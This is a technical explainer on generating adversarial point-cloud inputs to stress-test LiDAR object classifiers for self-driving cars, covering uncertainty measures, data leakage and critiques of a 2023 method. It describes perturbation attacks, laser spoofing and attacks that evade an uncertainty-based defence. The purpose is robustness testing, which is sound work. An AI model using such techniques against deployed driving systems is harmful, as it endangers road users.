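# Generating adversarial test inputs for LiDAR object classifiers in autonomous driving

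## LiDAR classifiers and adversarial test inputs

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, is a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Most highly automated cars carry at least one, and their software uses its measurements to keep an updated list of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians nearby. A classifier is the part of that software that identifies an object from the laser points on its surface. An adversarial test input is a set of points from a real object, shifted slightly within a fixed limit, that makes the classifier fail or become uncertain although the object itself has not changed. Security researchers developed such inputs as attacks, and test engineers use them to find weaknesses before a car reaches the road. *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation* (Unal, Catak and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that generates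 them for LiDAR objects by searching for points that make the classifier as uncertain as possible.

### From laser returns to a point cloud

A LiDAR emits a short pulse of infrared light and times its return. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the distance as

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\tau,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\tau$ the time of the round trip. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has met something 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the result by 15 centimetres. The sensor also records the horizontal and vertical angle of each beam. Distance and angles together fix a point with coordinates x, y and z, and a sweep across the whole field of view yields a point cloud, the set of all the points in one scan.

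One scan of a street holds a great many points: *Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains* (2024) lists between 40,000 and 150,000 for four common driving datasets. Each object gets only a small share of them. *MDT3D* (2023) gives these averages per object:

| Dataset | Sensor | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 64 beams | 253 | 155 | 135 |
| nuScenes | 32 beams | 108 | 12 | 17 |
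| Waymo | 64 beams | 530 | 91 | 163 |

Twelve LiDAR points give a classifier little information for recognising a person, and moving one of them changes a twelfth of its input.

Distant objects return fewer points because the beams leave the sensor at fixed angles and spread apart as they travel. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated from the beam angles of an 80-beam roadside sensor that 43 beams cross a car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. The points also spread out horizontally, so doubling the distance leaves roughly a quarter of them. According to Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, the power that reaches the detector falls with the square of the distance, so some faint returns from far or dark surfaces never register. Smaller objects return fewer points too. Cui and colleagues found about as many points on a bicycle at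 20 metres as on a car at 40. Their sensor stood beside the road, but *nuScenes* (2019), which used a sensor on a moving vehicle, also reports more points on cars than on pedestrians or bicycles.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes the points of one object, already cut out of the scene, and assigns them one class. Ordinary image networks are poorly suited to point clouds. An image has a fixed grid of pixels, whereas a point cloud is sparse and has neither a grid nor an order (Kim and Kaur, 2024, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*). Shuffling the list of points does not change the object, so it should not change the output. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network with this property. It applies the same small network to every point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the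 points. This maximum does not depend on the order of the points.

The last layer turns one raw number per class, $z_i$, into class scores. The usual function for this is the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A softmax converts raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 for car, truck and bus into scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores sum to one for any input, including a cloud of points unlike anything in the training data. A score of 0.9 for "car" is therefore relative to the other available classes and doesn't guarantee that the object is a car. Unal and colleagues, whose classifier chooses among nine classes, describe a softmax output in two places and a sigmoid in a third. Softmax is the more plausible reading, because a sigmoid maps each number to between zero and one separately and would not make the scores sum to one.

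Unlike a classifier that receives an object already cut out of the scan, a detector takes the whole scan, finds the objects in it, draws a box around each and labels them. It can therefore miss an object, report one that does not exist or put the box in the wrong place, errors that such a classifier cannot make. Kim and Kaur consider detectors harder to attack, since a perturbation (the change to the point cloud) has to mislead many candidate boxes at once.

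Most of the recent evidence concerns detectors. *Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six of them. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compared two recent detectors with two older ones and found the recent ones just as vulnerable. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) built a test framework for detection and for segmentation, which labels every point in a scan. It left out object classification on the grounds that driving relies on the other two tasks. Research on attacking classifiers continues, but largely on clean digital shapes, such as those from the ModelNet40 and ShapeNet collections used in *Topo-ADV* (2026).

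This leaves little research on classifiers of real LiDAR objects. Detector studies do show which changes to real scans harm detection. Chandorkar and colleagues found that distant objects, which have few points, were more vulnerable to most attacks, as expected. But when the attack shifted point coordinates, nearby objects were about as vulnerable as distant ones. Such results can guide what to test in a classifier, but they cannot be used to determine its failure rate.

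### What makes a test input adversarial

The point cloud $x$ of an object with $n$ points and true label $y$ is a table of $n$ rows and three columns. *Less Is More* (2025) defines shifting the points as adding a second table $\Delta$ of the same size. For an average KITTI car, $\Delta$ contains 759 numbers that a search can adjust. The result $x + \Delta$ is an adversarial test input if a search for classifier failure produced it, its true label is still $y$, and its distance from $x$ stays within the noise budget, the largest perturbation that the tester allows. If the predicted class now differs from $y$, a label change has occurred. Other attacks add or delete points, which changes the table's length.

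Adversarial inputs differ from random noise in that a search finds them. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari arranged perturbations in levels, beginning with random points that moved in random directions. All six detectors withstood that level, but none withstood the higher levels, which first moved random points towards the object's centre and then targeted the outer points that form its contour. Most random changes have no effect, so a classifier that passes a noise test may still fail on similar inputs.

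Simulated fog, snow or motion blur in a test set imitates conditions that a car will meet, and nobody tunes it to a particular model, so accuracy under simulated fog estimates accuracy in real fog. An adversarial test input shows only that a failure exists within the budget, not how often anything similar would happen on the road. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also object that when a model fails under a strong attack, it is hard to tell whether the model was weak or the attack unusually good. This is a serious problem for ranking models, but it matters less to a tester who is collecting failures to repair, because each one is a real error of that model however it was found.

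In a physical attack, someone interferes with the sensor or the scene. For example, a roadside device can fire laser pulses at a passing LiDAR to make phantom points appear or real ones vanish. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated both effects on real driving sequences. They injected 100 to 1,000 points in the shape of a vehicle, or deleted 90 to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle. They based these ranges on what attack hardware has achieved. To make an adversarial test input, a tester instead edits the points after the sensor has recorded them. This requires no attack hardware, but the result may be one that no sensor could record.

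### White-box and black-box access

Search methods differ in how much access to the model they require. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's internals, most importantly its gradients. A gradient gives which way to shift each coordinate of each point to worsen the output, and how fast the output would worsen, so the search can move all the points at once in a harmful direction. With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, and has to find harmful directions by trial and error. In the framework of Gkillas and colleagues, attacks reach each model through a small web interface. Black-box attacks call only the function that returns predictions, while white-box attacks also call one that returns gradients.

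White-box attacks can be much stronger than black-box attacks. In tests by Chandorkar and colleagues, the detector CenterPoint lost 65.5% of its average precision, a standard detection score, on cars in nuScenes when a white-box attack shifted the points. It lost nothing under the black-box attack, and black-box losses across all four detectors mostly stayed below 2.6%. The researchers conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks, but testing a single black-box method can't establish this, because a better search might do more harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated other attacks that need no access to the model, and found that the detectors with the best scores on clean data tended to be the most vulnerable to injected points.

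Unal and colleagues call their method grey-box, a software-testing term for a mixture of white-box and black-box testing, although they also state that it needs no prior knowledge of the network's architecture. Their search does not use gradients, but it does require enough control over the model to run it many times with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), because it measures uncertainty by the spread of the resulting scores. The method therefore suits a developer testing an in-house model better than an outsider with a finished product.

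### From images to LiDAR objects

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, trace adversarial examples to the end of 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that a barely visible change to an image could alter its predicted class. Most later methods increase the model's loss, a number that training is meant to reduce and that grows as the model's scores move away from the true label.

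Xiang, Qi and Li made the first adversarial point clouds in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018). They had white-box access to a PointNet classifier and used shapes from ModelNet40. They searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier output a wrong class of their choosing. Shifting existing points succeeded every time within an acceptable perturbation budget. They also added points, starting them at PointNet's critical points, which supply the largest feature values and so determine the output. Adding three small clusters or miniature objects worked in 99.3% of cases, and adding one worked in 78.8%. They did not delete points, so that the cloud would still cover the object's surface.

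Many early attacks on point clouds adapted image methods and, according to *PWAVEP* (2026), often left stray points visibly off the surface. Later work added geometric constraints that keep the shape smooth.

Tuna and colleagues followed the gradient of the model's uncertainty instead of the gradient of its loss. They reasoned that a model is least reliable, and its uncertainty high, where it has had little training data. They got their best results by combining the two gradients, but tested only on small images. Catak, Unal and others then applied the idea to LiDAR objects in the January 2023 study. They replaced the gradient with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that improves a population of candidates over many generations.

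### Three goals that compete

The 2023 method has three simultaneous objectives: increase the classifier's uncertainty, change its predicted label and keep the perturbation small. Minimizing the perturbation alone would leave the input unchanged. A very large perturbation will confuse any classifier, but it may also distort the object so much that the original label no longer applies, which makes the test invalid.

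The goals of raising uncertainty and changing the label can also conflict. If a classifier scores a car at 0.36 for car, 0.34 for truck and 0.30 for bus, it is nearly undecided but still correct. If a further shift raises the truck score to 0.97, the label has changed and most of the uncertainty visible in the scores is gone. The two goals agree near the border between classes, where a small shift raises uncertainty and may change the label. Beyond the border, a search that keeps trying to increase uncertainty has a reason to turn back. The weight a tester gives each goal therefore determines which kind of failure the search finds.

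The work follows a fixed order. The tester cuts labelled objects out of LiDAR scans, trains a classifier on them and chooses a measure of its uncertainty. The tester then sets the noise budget and the formula that weighs the three goals, and runs the search. After discarding every result that no longer represents the original object, the tester works out which of the remaining failures matter for driving, then retrains the classifier on the generated inputs and measures any improvement.

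## Preparing the data and the classifier

Unal and colleagues took their objects from Level 5, a driving dataset from Lyft that Woven by Toyota now distributes. According to Woven by Toyota's *Perception Dataset*, a fleet of automated vehicles recorded it within one bounded area. The recordings come in scenes of 25 to 45 seconds, and human annotators drew labelled boxes around the objects in 55,000 frames, according to Weights & Biases' *An Exploration of Lyft's Self Driving Car Dataset*. Unal and colleagues kept 10% of the roughly 37 GB of LiDAR data, without explaining how they chose it. They then cut out the points of each labelled object, which turned a dataset for training detectors into one for training classifiers. The nine classes are animal, bicycle, bus, car, emergency vehicle, motorcycle, other vehicle, pedestrian and truck.

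Cars far outnumber everything else in Level 5, so a classifier could score well by labeling nearly every object a car. Detectors trained on the full scenes perform poorly on the rare classes. In MMDetection3D's *Lyft Dataset*, a guide to using the data with a detection toolkit, an example detector has an average precision of 0.422 on cars, 0.066 on pedestrians and 0.0 on both animals and emergency vehicles. The guide attributes the low scores partly to this imbalance and partly to a strict rule on how well the boxes must fit.

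To correct the imbalance, Unal and colleagues discarded some of the cars (undersampling) and multiplied the examples of the rare classes (oversampling). They used 67% of the resulting objects for training and 33% for testing. A simpler option is to train on fewer classes. *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2022) also cropped objects from Level 5, but trained only on pedestrians, cars and cyclists. Using nine classes makes the test more demanding, but even after oversampling, the data still contain only a handful of different animals.

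The main classifier in the 2023 study is a dense (fully connected) network with hidden layers of 100, 200 and 100 units and one output per class. During training, dropout switches off each unit with a probability of 0.09 so that the network does not rely on only a few units. Dropout also stays on at prediction time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Before any adversarial training, the network classified 62% of objects correctly, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine equally common classes. Unal and colleagues also trained a PointNet, which reached about 85%.

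### Why the order of the points matters

A dense network takes a fixed-length list of numbers, here $(x_1, y_1, z_1, x_2, y_2, z_2, \dots)$, and has separate weights for each position in the list. Real objects have anywhere from a few points to several hundred, so preprocessing has to drop points from large clouds and pad small ones. Unal and colleagues do not state how they did this, and the choice affects the test. If the padding is zeros, a search that can change every number may move the padded points onto the object, adding points that the sensor never measured.

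The order of the list causes a further problem. If two points on a car are three metres apart and swap places in the list, the car is unchanged, but the Euclidean distance between the old and new lists is about 4.2 metres, and the network may classify the car differently. A LiDAR usually outputs its points in scanning order, which gives a dense network some regularity to learn from, but one extra return at the start of the list shifts every later point by one place.

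Sorting the points does not solve this. Suppose the list is sorted by $x$ and begins with a point at $x = 1.00$ metres and a height of 0.2 metres, followed by one at $x = 1.01$ metres and a height of 1.5 metres. Moving the first point forward by two centimetres reverses their order, so the first height in the list jumps from 0.2 to 1.5 metres. Qi and colleagues point out that, in general, no way of sorting points in space is stable under small shifts. When they classified ModelNet40 shapes, a dense network reached 24.2% accuracy on unsorted points and 45.0% on sorted ones, while a basic PointNet reached 87.1%.

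*Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) writes PointNet as

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\max_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big),$$

where the network $\phi$ computes each point's features and the network $\rho$ turns their maxima into class scores. Suppose three points have the features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The maxima are 0.7 and 0.9 in whatever order the points come. The third point supplies neither of them, so it can move without any effect on the output as long as its features stay below 0.7 and 0.9. The other two are critical points, and moving either of them can change the answer.

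Repeating a point does not change the maxima either. A tester can therefore pad a small cloud with copies of its own points, as long as the search moves all copies of a point together.

Qi and colleagues proved that a cloud has at most as many critical points as the network has features, which numbered 1,024 in the version they tested. Their shapes also had 1,024 points each, and deleting half of these at random lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. In a pedestrian with 12 points, probably almost every point is critical, because the network has far more features than the pedestrian has points. Robustness on dense digital shapes is therefore weak evidence of robustness on sparse LiDAR objects.

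A perturbation of the same size is therefore a change in the object's shape for PointNet but a change in an ordered list of points for a dense network, whose failure may depend on that order. A tester can check for this by shuffling the points of the original and perturbed objects several times. If shuffling alone changes the predicted class, the perturbation did not cause the failure.

PointNet gives exactly the same output whatever the order of the points, but it has to learn to handle rotation. It includes a small network that turns each cloud towards a standard orientation, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Qi and colleagues also scaled every shape to fit inside a sphere of radius one. Doing the same to LiDAR objects removes their absolute size, which helps distinguish a car from a bus. The tester must also keep each object's scale factor to convert a perturbation back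 into metres.

### When test objects leak into training

A test score is meaningful only if the test objects are new to the classifier. If the training data contains information about them, a problem called leakage, the score is too high.

The flow diagram in the 2023 study shows class imbalance being corrected before the data is split into training and test sets. If oversampling leaves four copies of one animal and the split is random, a copy in the test set has a 96% chance of having at least one other copy in the training set, since the chance that the other three all land in the test set is $0.33^3 \approx 0.04$. Unal and colleagues do not say whether they copied objects or created synthetic ones by blending similar examples, but blending also causes leakage between the two sets. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) explains that some synthetic training examples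 then derive from originals in the test set, while other synthetic examples end up in the test set.

Oversampling before splitting the data is a common error, and it can greatly inflate scores. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of oversampling, describes more than 20 studies that reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth. Their scores fell sharply when the data were split first. Of 71 papers on oversampling methods that the review examined, 36 did not report whether they oversampled only the training data.

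Leakage would inflate scores most for the classes with the fewest real examples. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer, one of whom described unexpectedly high performance in scenarios with little data. The 2023 results fit that description. After retraining, the dense network scored 0.76 on animals and 0.73 on emergency vehicles, against 0.72 on cars. Balanced training also helps rare classes, so this does not prove leakage, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with the data split first.

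Repeated views of the same vehicle cause leakage even without oversampling. Weights & Biases notes that Level 5 tracks each object from frame to frame within a scene, so one car can yield dozens of nearly identical crops. If three of them remain after the data is cut to 10%, a random 67/33 split will place crops of that car on both sides of the split about two-thirds of the time. Unal and colleagues do not say whether they kept scenes whole. *Towards classification-based representation learning for place recognition on LiDAR scans* (2025) kept nuScenes scenes whole because neighbouring samples in a scene are so similar.

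Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured the effect of leakage on a detector for camera images. They began with separate driving sequences for training and testing, then replaced some training images with copies of test images. Copying 10% of the test images, which made up 4% of the training set, raised the mean average precision from 0.486 to 0.595. Copying all the test images raised it to 0.835. Near-duplicates would probably have a smaller effect than these exact copies. The figures for LiDAR crops may also differ.

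Leakage can also distort the adversarial test. A classifier that has memorised a near-duplicate of an object is likely to be more confident about that object, so the search may need a larger perturbation to cause a misclassification. The classifier then appears more robust than it would be on a new object.

### What cropping removes

A crop contains one object at one moment, but a driving system has much more information. MMDetection3D's usual set-up for Level 5 combines ten consecutive LiDAR sweeps, and the example solution from Woven by Toyota adds a detailed map of the road. Twelve points may be ambiguous alone but clearly a pedestrian if they have been moving along the pavement at walking pace. A label change on a crop is therefore a real classifier error, but the complete system might still have identified the object correctly.

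Cropping also makes the task easier because the boxes in Level 5 come from human annotators. A car has to rely on boxes from its own detector, which may cut off part of an object or include some of the road. Testing the classifier on slightly shifted boxes would show how much it depends on a clean crop.

### Objects that the classifier already gets wrong

If a classifier mistakes a truck for a bus before the search begins, the same mistake afterwards is no evidence that the perturbation did anything. With an accuracy of 62%, this applies to 38 of every 100 objects. The rate of label changes should therefore count only objects that the classifier had right at the start:

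$$\text{label-change rate} = \frac{\text{objects correct before and wrong after}}{\text{objects correct before}}.$$

Suppose the network gets 60 of 100 objects wrong after the search. If these include the original 38 errors, the perturbations changed the predicted label for 22 of the 62 objects the network originally classified correctly, a rate of 35% rather than 60%. Because dropout makes predictions vary between runs, the tester also has to define in advance what counts as correct, for example by using the prediction made with dropout switched off.

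Accuracy differs between classes, so the number of eligible objects does too. Unal and colleagues report results for each class only for the retrained network, so readers can't tell how many animals or trucks the original network classified correctly.

### A checklist for preparation

1. Split the data by scene before doing anything else. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research with machine learning, treats any processing before the split as a source of leakage. Level 5 has no official division into training and validation data, but MMDetection3D supplies one that takes account of how many objects of each class the scenes contain. Separating whole recording sessions is safer still, and *LynxScenes* (2026), a dataset for outdoor robots, does this. Level 5 does not track objects from one scene to another, so a parked car that the fleet passed twice may otherwise appear on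 both sides.

2. Balance only the training part. The test part should contain each real object without added copies, even if that leaves few animals. If a class has only a handful of test objects, report the number beside the score or leave the class out.

3. Record clean accuracy for each class. Use unperturbed test objects, and repeat the measurement with the points shuffled if the network depends on their order. Overall accuracy is not enough, because cars dominate an unbalanced test set.

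4. Perturb only objects that the classifier gets right, and report how many of each class this excludes. Keep every object's scene, identifier, scale factor and original position relative to the sensor, since a centred crop no longer shows which directions the laser beams came from.

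## Measuring how unsure the classifier is

A search for uncertain inputs needs a number that rises as the classifier becomes less sure. The softmax score of the predicted class is a poor basis for this number. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025), softmax scores are often high even for inputs far from the training data, and they mix two kinds of uncertainty with different causes.

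### Too little data or ambiguous data

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data. If a classifier has seen only a handful of animals, many different weight settings fit those examples equally well but may disagree about the next animal. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves. Twelve points on a distant, narrow, upright object may fit a pedestrian and a cyclist seen from behind equally well. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026) explain in *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* that more training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

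High epistemic uncertainty suggests a gap in the classifier's training that retraining might close. High aleatoric uncertainty may mean that the perturbation has erased the features that identified the object. In that case the original label is no longer justified, and retraining on it trains the classifier to assign labels without evidence. *OCCUQ* (2025), a study of driving perception, notes that the two kinds often cannot be separated, and that total uncertainty is high whenever either kind is.

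### Monte Carlo dropout step by step

With dropout left on at prediction time, the scores for the same object vary from run to run. If dropout follows every hidden layer of the dense network in the 2023 study, it turns off about 36 of the 400 hidden units in each run. The runs substitute for many separately trained networks, which would take more compute.

Tuna and colleagues compute the mean variance in four steps:

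1. Run the object through the network $T$ times with dropout on. Run $t$ gives a score $p_{t,c}$ for each of the $C$ classes.
2. Average the scores of each class over the runs. The class with the highest average is the prediction.

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,c}$$

3. Compute the variance of each class score over the runs.

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_{t,c}-\bar p_c)^2$$

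4. Average these variances over the classes.

$$U_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sigma_c^2$$

Predictive entropy needs only the averages from step 2:

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the classifier assigns all the probability to one class, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely.

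Suppose a classifier has only two classes, car and truck. Over four runs, its car scores for object A are 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and each truck score is 1 minus the car score. The mean car score is 0.6, so the deviations are 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, and their squares average 0.05. The truck scores vary by the same amount, so the mean variance across the two classes is also 0.05. Object B gets a car score of 0.6 in every run, so its mean variance is 0.

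| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean car score | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean variance | 0.05 | 0 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.113 | 0 |

Entropy is the same for both objects because it depends only on the average scores. Variance is higher for A because its scores change from run to run, while every run gives B similarly ambiguous scores. Scores that vary across runs suggest too little training data, so researchers usually treat variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

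The last row of the table separates the two kinds of uncertainty within the predictive entropy. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) defines mutual information as the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs. For object A, the runs have an average entropy of 0.560 nats, and the remaining 0.113 nats comes from their disagreement. Because predictive entropy includes this disagreement, it is better read as a measure of total uncertainty, although *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

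Mean variance also depends on the number of classes. If the classifier had nine classes and gave the other seven a score of zero, the mean variance of the same four runs would be 0.011 instead of 0.05.

### The values in the 2023 study

Unal and colleagues name mean variance as their measure, but they are inconsistent about what it captures. They first say their primary focus is model uncertainty, then say they focus on aleatoric uncertainty and that mean variance quantifies it. Tuna and colleagues had already used the same measure for epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic reading is better, because a perfectly ambiguous object like B has zero variance.

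A bigger problem is that the reported values are too large to be variances of softmax scores. A chart of average uncertainty before and after retraining has an axis running from 1.45 to 1.75, but the variance of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the runs give 0 and the other half give 1. The nine softmax scores sum to one in every run, so their mean variance cannot exceed $8/81$, or about 0.10. Adding up the nine variances instead of averaging them gives at most 0.89, and the standard deviation of a single score is at most 0.5, so neither of these explains the chart's values.

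Predictive entropy could average 1.45, because its maximum for nine classes is 2.20 nats, but Unal and colleagues do not say that they plotted entropy. If the unit is nats, the highest class score can average at most 0.62. The retrained network reached an accuracy of 73%, so it would have to be clearly underconfident. Entropy in bits (base-2 logarithm, maximum 3.17) fits better, because an average of 1.45 bits allows the highest score to average up to about 0.77.

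The choice of measure changes which inputs a search finds. Entropy ranks objects A and B equally, whereas variance ranks A higher. The choice also changes the balance of terms in the objective, since an entropy of 1.6 is at least 16 times the largest possible mean variance for nine softmax scores.

Uncertainty values from different networks are hard to compare even when the measure is clear. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (2020), entropy rose as the dropout rate increased from 0.05 to 0.4. According to *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a medical imaging study, too low a dropout rate may underestimate uncertainty. A tester should therefore report the formula, the base of the logarithm, the dropout rate and the number of runs with every uncertainty value.

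### How many runs are enough

A finite number of runs gives only an estimate of the true variance, the value that infinitely many runs would produce. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give the exact noise in this estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}[V_T] = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}\,\mu_2^2\right).$$

Here $V_T$ is the variance estimated from $T$ runs, $\mu_2$ is the true variance and $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of a score's deviation from its mean. The estimate divides by $T-1$ because dividing by $T$ would make it slightly too low on average.

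Suppose that a network's car score for some object is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 with equal probability. Then $\mu_2$ is 0.05 and $\mu_4$ is 0.0041, and the square root of the formula gives the typical error:

| Runs | Typical error | Share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.029 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 29% |
| 30 | 0.008 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.006 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.004 | 8% |

Halving the error takes about four times as many runs and proportionally more computation. If a search tries 100 candidates in each of 100 generations, with 50 runs per candidate, it needs 500,000 runs for a single object.

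Noise does more harm in a search than in a single measurement, because the search keeps the candidates with the highest estimates and so favours those whose variance was overestimated. If 100 candidates all have a true variance of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.085 with 10 runs each and about 0.065 with 50. The next generation then descends from candidates that were no better than the rest.

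The tester can use the same random dropout patterns for every candidate in a generation, so that differences between candidates come mostly from their points. Pim and Pryer reuse patterns similarly to reduce the noise in the difference between an estimate that takes little computation and one that takes a lot. The tester can also measure the winning candidates again with new patterns. Ledda and colleagues used 30 runs while searching for perturbations and 100 to measure the results.

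Experiments on other tasks suggest that a few dozen runs are often enough:

- In *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021), which used an image detector, estimates were least stable below 10 runs and changed little beyond 40.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), on aligning a car's sensors, reports clear gains between 5 and 25 runs and settles on 25.
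- *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 runs and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

These experiments may understate how many runs a search needs. In the glioma study, for instance, the number of runs counted as sufficient once the average uncertainty stopped changing much. But an average over many inputs stabilizes after fewer runs than the value for one input, and a search compares individual candidates. Tuna and colleagues used 50 runs. Unal and colleagues give no number in their description of the method, so readers cannot tell how much noise affected their search.

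### Measuring uncertainty in a single run

Researchers have recently been looking for alternatives to repeated runs of LiDAR models, mainly because repeated runs are too slow for a moving car. *Invascal* (2026), a method for labelling every point in a scan, trains the network to output a distribution over possible class scores, so one run provides both a prediction and its uncertainty. This would also help a test generator, since the measure has no dropout noise and needs one run instead of 50.

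Other methods measure how similar an input is to the training data. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair describe the surface around each LiDAR point by properties such as flatness and steepness, and record how these are distributed within each class of the training data. A point whose surroundings are rare in every class gets a high epistemic uncertainty. They compute this before training any network, so the value doesn't depend on which network they use. This is a drawback for adversarial testing, because a search guided by it would favour unusual shapes whether or not they were hard for the classifier. The search could also produce shapes that no real object has.

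*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measures familiarity from a detector's internal features, so the value depends on the model under test. It then uses this value to correct the detector's confidence scores.

### Whether high uncertainty marks errors

Searching for uncertain inputs helps find failures only if uncertain predictions are wrong more often than confident ones, which is usually the case for inputs from existing attacks. Zhang, Du and colleagues examined images from six attack and testing tools. Most of the adversarial images had a small gap between the two highest class scores, and their predicted class often changed when dropout was on. These two measures separated adversarial images from correctly classified ones better than predictive entropy or mutual information did.

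Evidence from driving is weaker. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) used the spread of a network's steering predictions to forecast when a simulated car would leave the road. With 32 dropout runs, the method predicted 92% of failures one to three seconds ahead, but only 37% of its warnings were correct. Using 64 or 128 runs did not help. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks predicted 96% of failures, and 79% of its warnings were correct. The limit was therefore dropout itself. The simulated car used a camera, so these figures may not apply to LiDAR.

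Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration error of a LiDAR detector on nuScenes, which is the average gap between the detector's confidence and the share of its detections that were correct. The error was 15.5 percentage points for the ordinary detector and 16.5 with Monte Carlo dropout. They attribute dropout's poor result partly to the fact that boxes are hard to match between runs when objects are close together. A classifier of single objects does not have this problem. They used only six runs, but report that changing the number did not help.

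Corrupting the sensor data, for example with simulated snow, raised the ordinary detector's calibration error to 22.5 points. Adversarial perturbations also move inputs away from the training data, so confidence may be least reliable on the inputs that a search produces.

Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair used four LiDAR mapping datasets to test whether using their uncertainty estimate in training made errors and uncertainty coincide more closely. It did in only half of the configurations they tried.

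### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Perturbations can change uncertainty without changing the predicted class. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) moved correctly classified images towards the border between classes and misclassified images away from it, without any crossing it. This kept accuracy the same but made the classifiers more confident in many of their errors than in their correct answers. In the strongest attack on the image classifier EfficientNet, almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong, although overall accuracy remained at about 78%.

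That result used softmax scores, but Monte Carlo dropout was vulnerable too. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate among the predictions a user would accept, averaged over all confidence thresholds. For a network with 30 dropout runs, a black-box attack raised this average from 9.5% to 27.5%. The figures were almost identical with 10 runs. The attacker needed to know the true labels, which a tester has anyway.

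Ledda and colleagues distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. The uncertainty term in the 2023 method works like an underconfidence attack because it pushes uncertainty up whether or not the classifier's answer is wrong. Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. On small images, these reduced the variance under Monte Carlo dropout to about 0.0001 without lowering accuracy.

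They also say that when an attack pushes an input into a wrong class, variance first rises as the prediction changes from right to wrong, then falls as the wrong class takes over. An attack that continues past the class boundary can therefore produce a confident mistake. They cite an earlier defence that rejected images with high variance under dropout and caught 96% of adversarial images. A later attack evaded it 98% of the time by also lowering the variance, but needed large perturbations to do so.

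A search for high uncertainty tends to miss such mistakes. If uncertainty were its only objective, it would rank a truck that the classifier confidently labels a car below a truck that the classifier narrowly labels correctly. The 2023 objective also rewards a label change, so it can still find confident mistakes, but among candidates whose label changed, its uncertainty term favours those the classifier is less sure about. Confident mistakes may be more dangerous, because a self-driving car that slows down when its classifier is unsure would get no warning.

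Finding confident errors requires a search that rewards both a wrong label and low uncertainty. Zhang, Du and colleagues built a genetic search, KuK, to target combinations of confidence and correctness that the six existing tools had largely missed, including confident errors. On one image classifier, 97.5% of these unusual inputs got past a defence, compared with 5.5% of ordinary adversarial images.

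## Setting the noise budget

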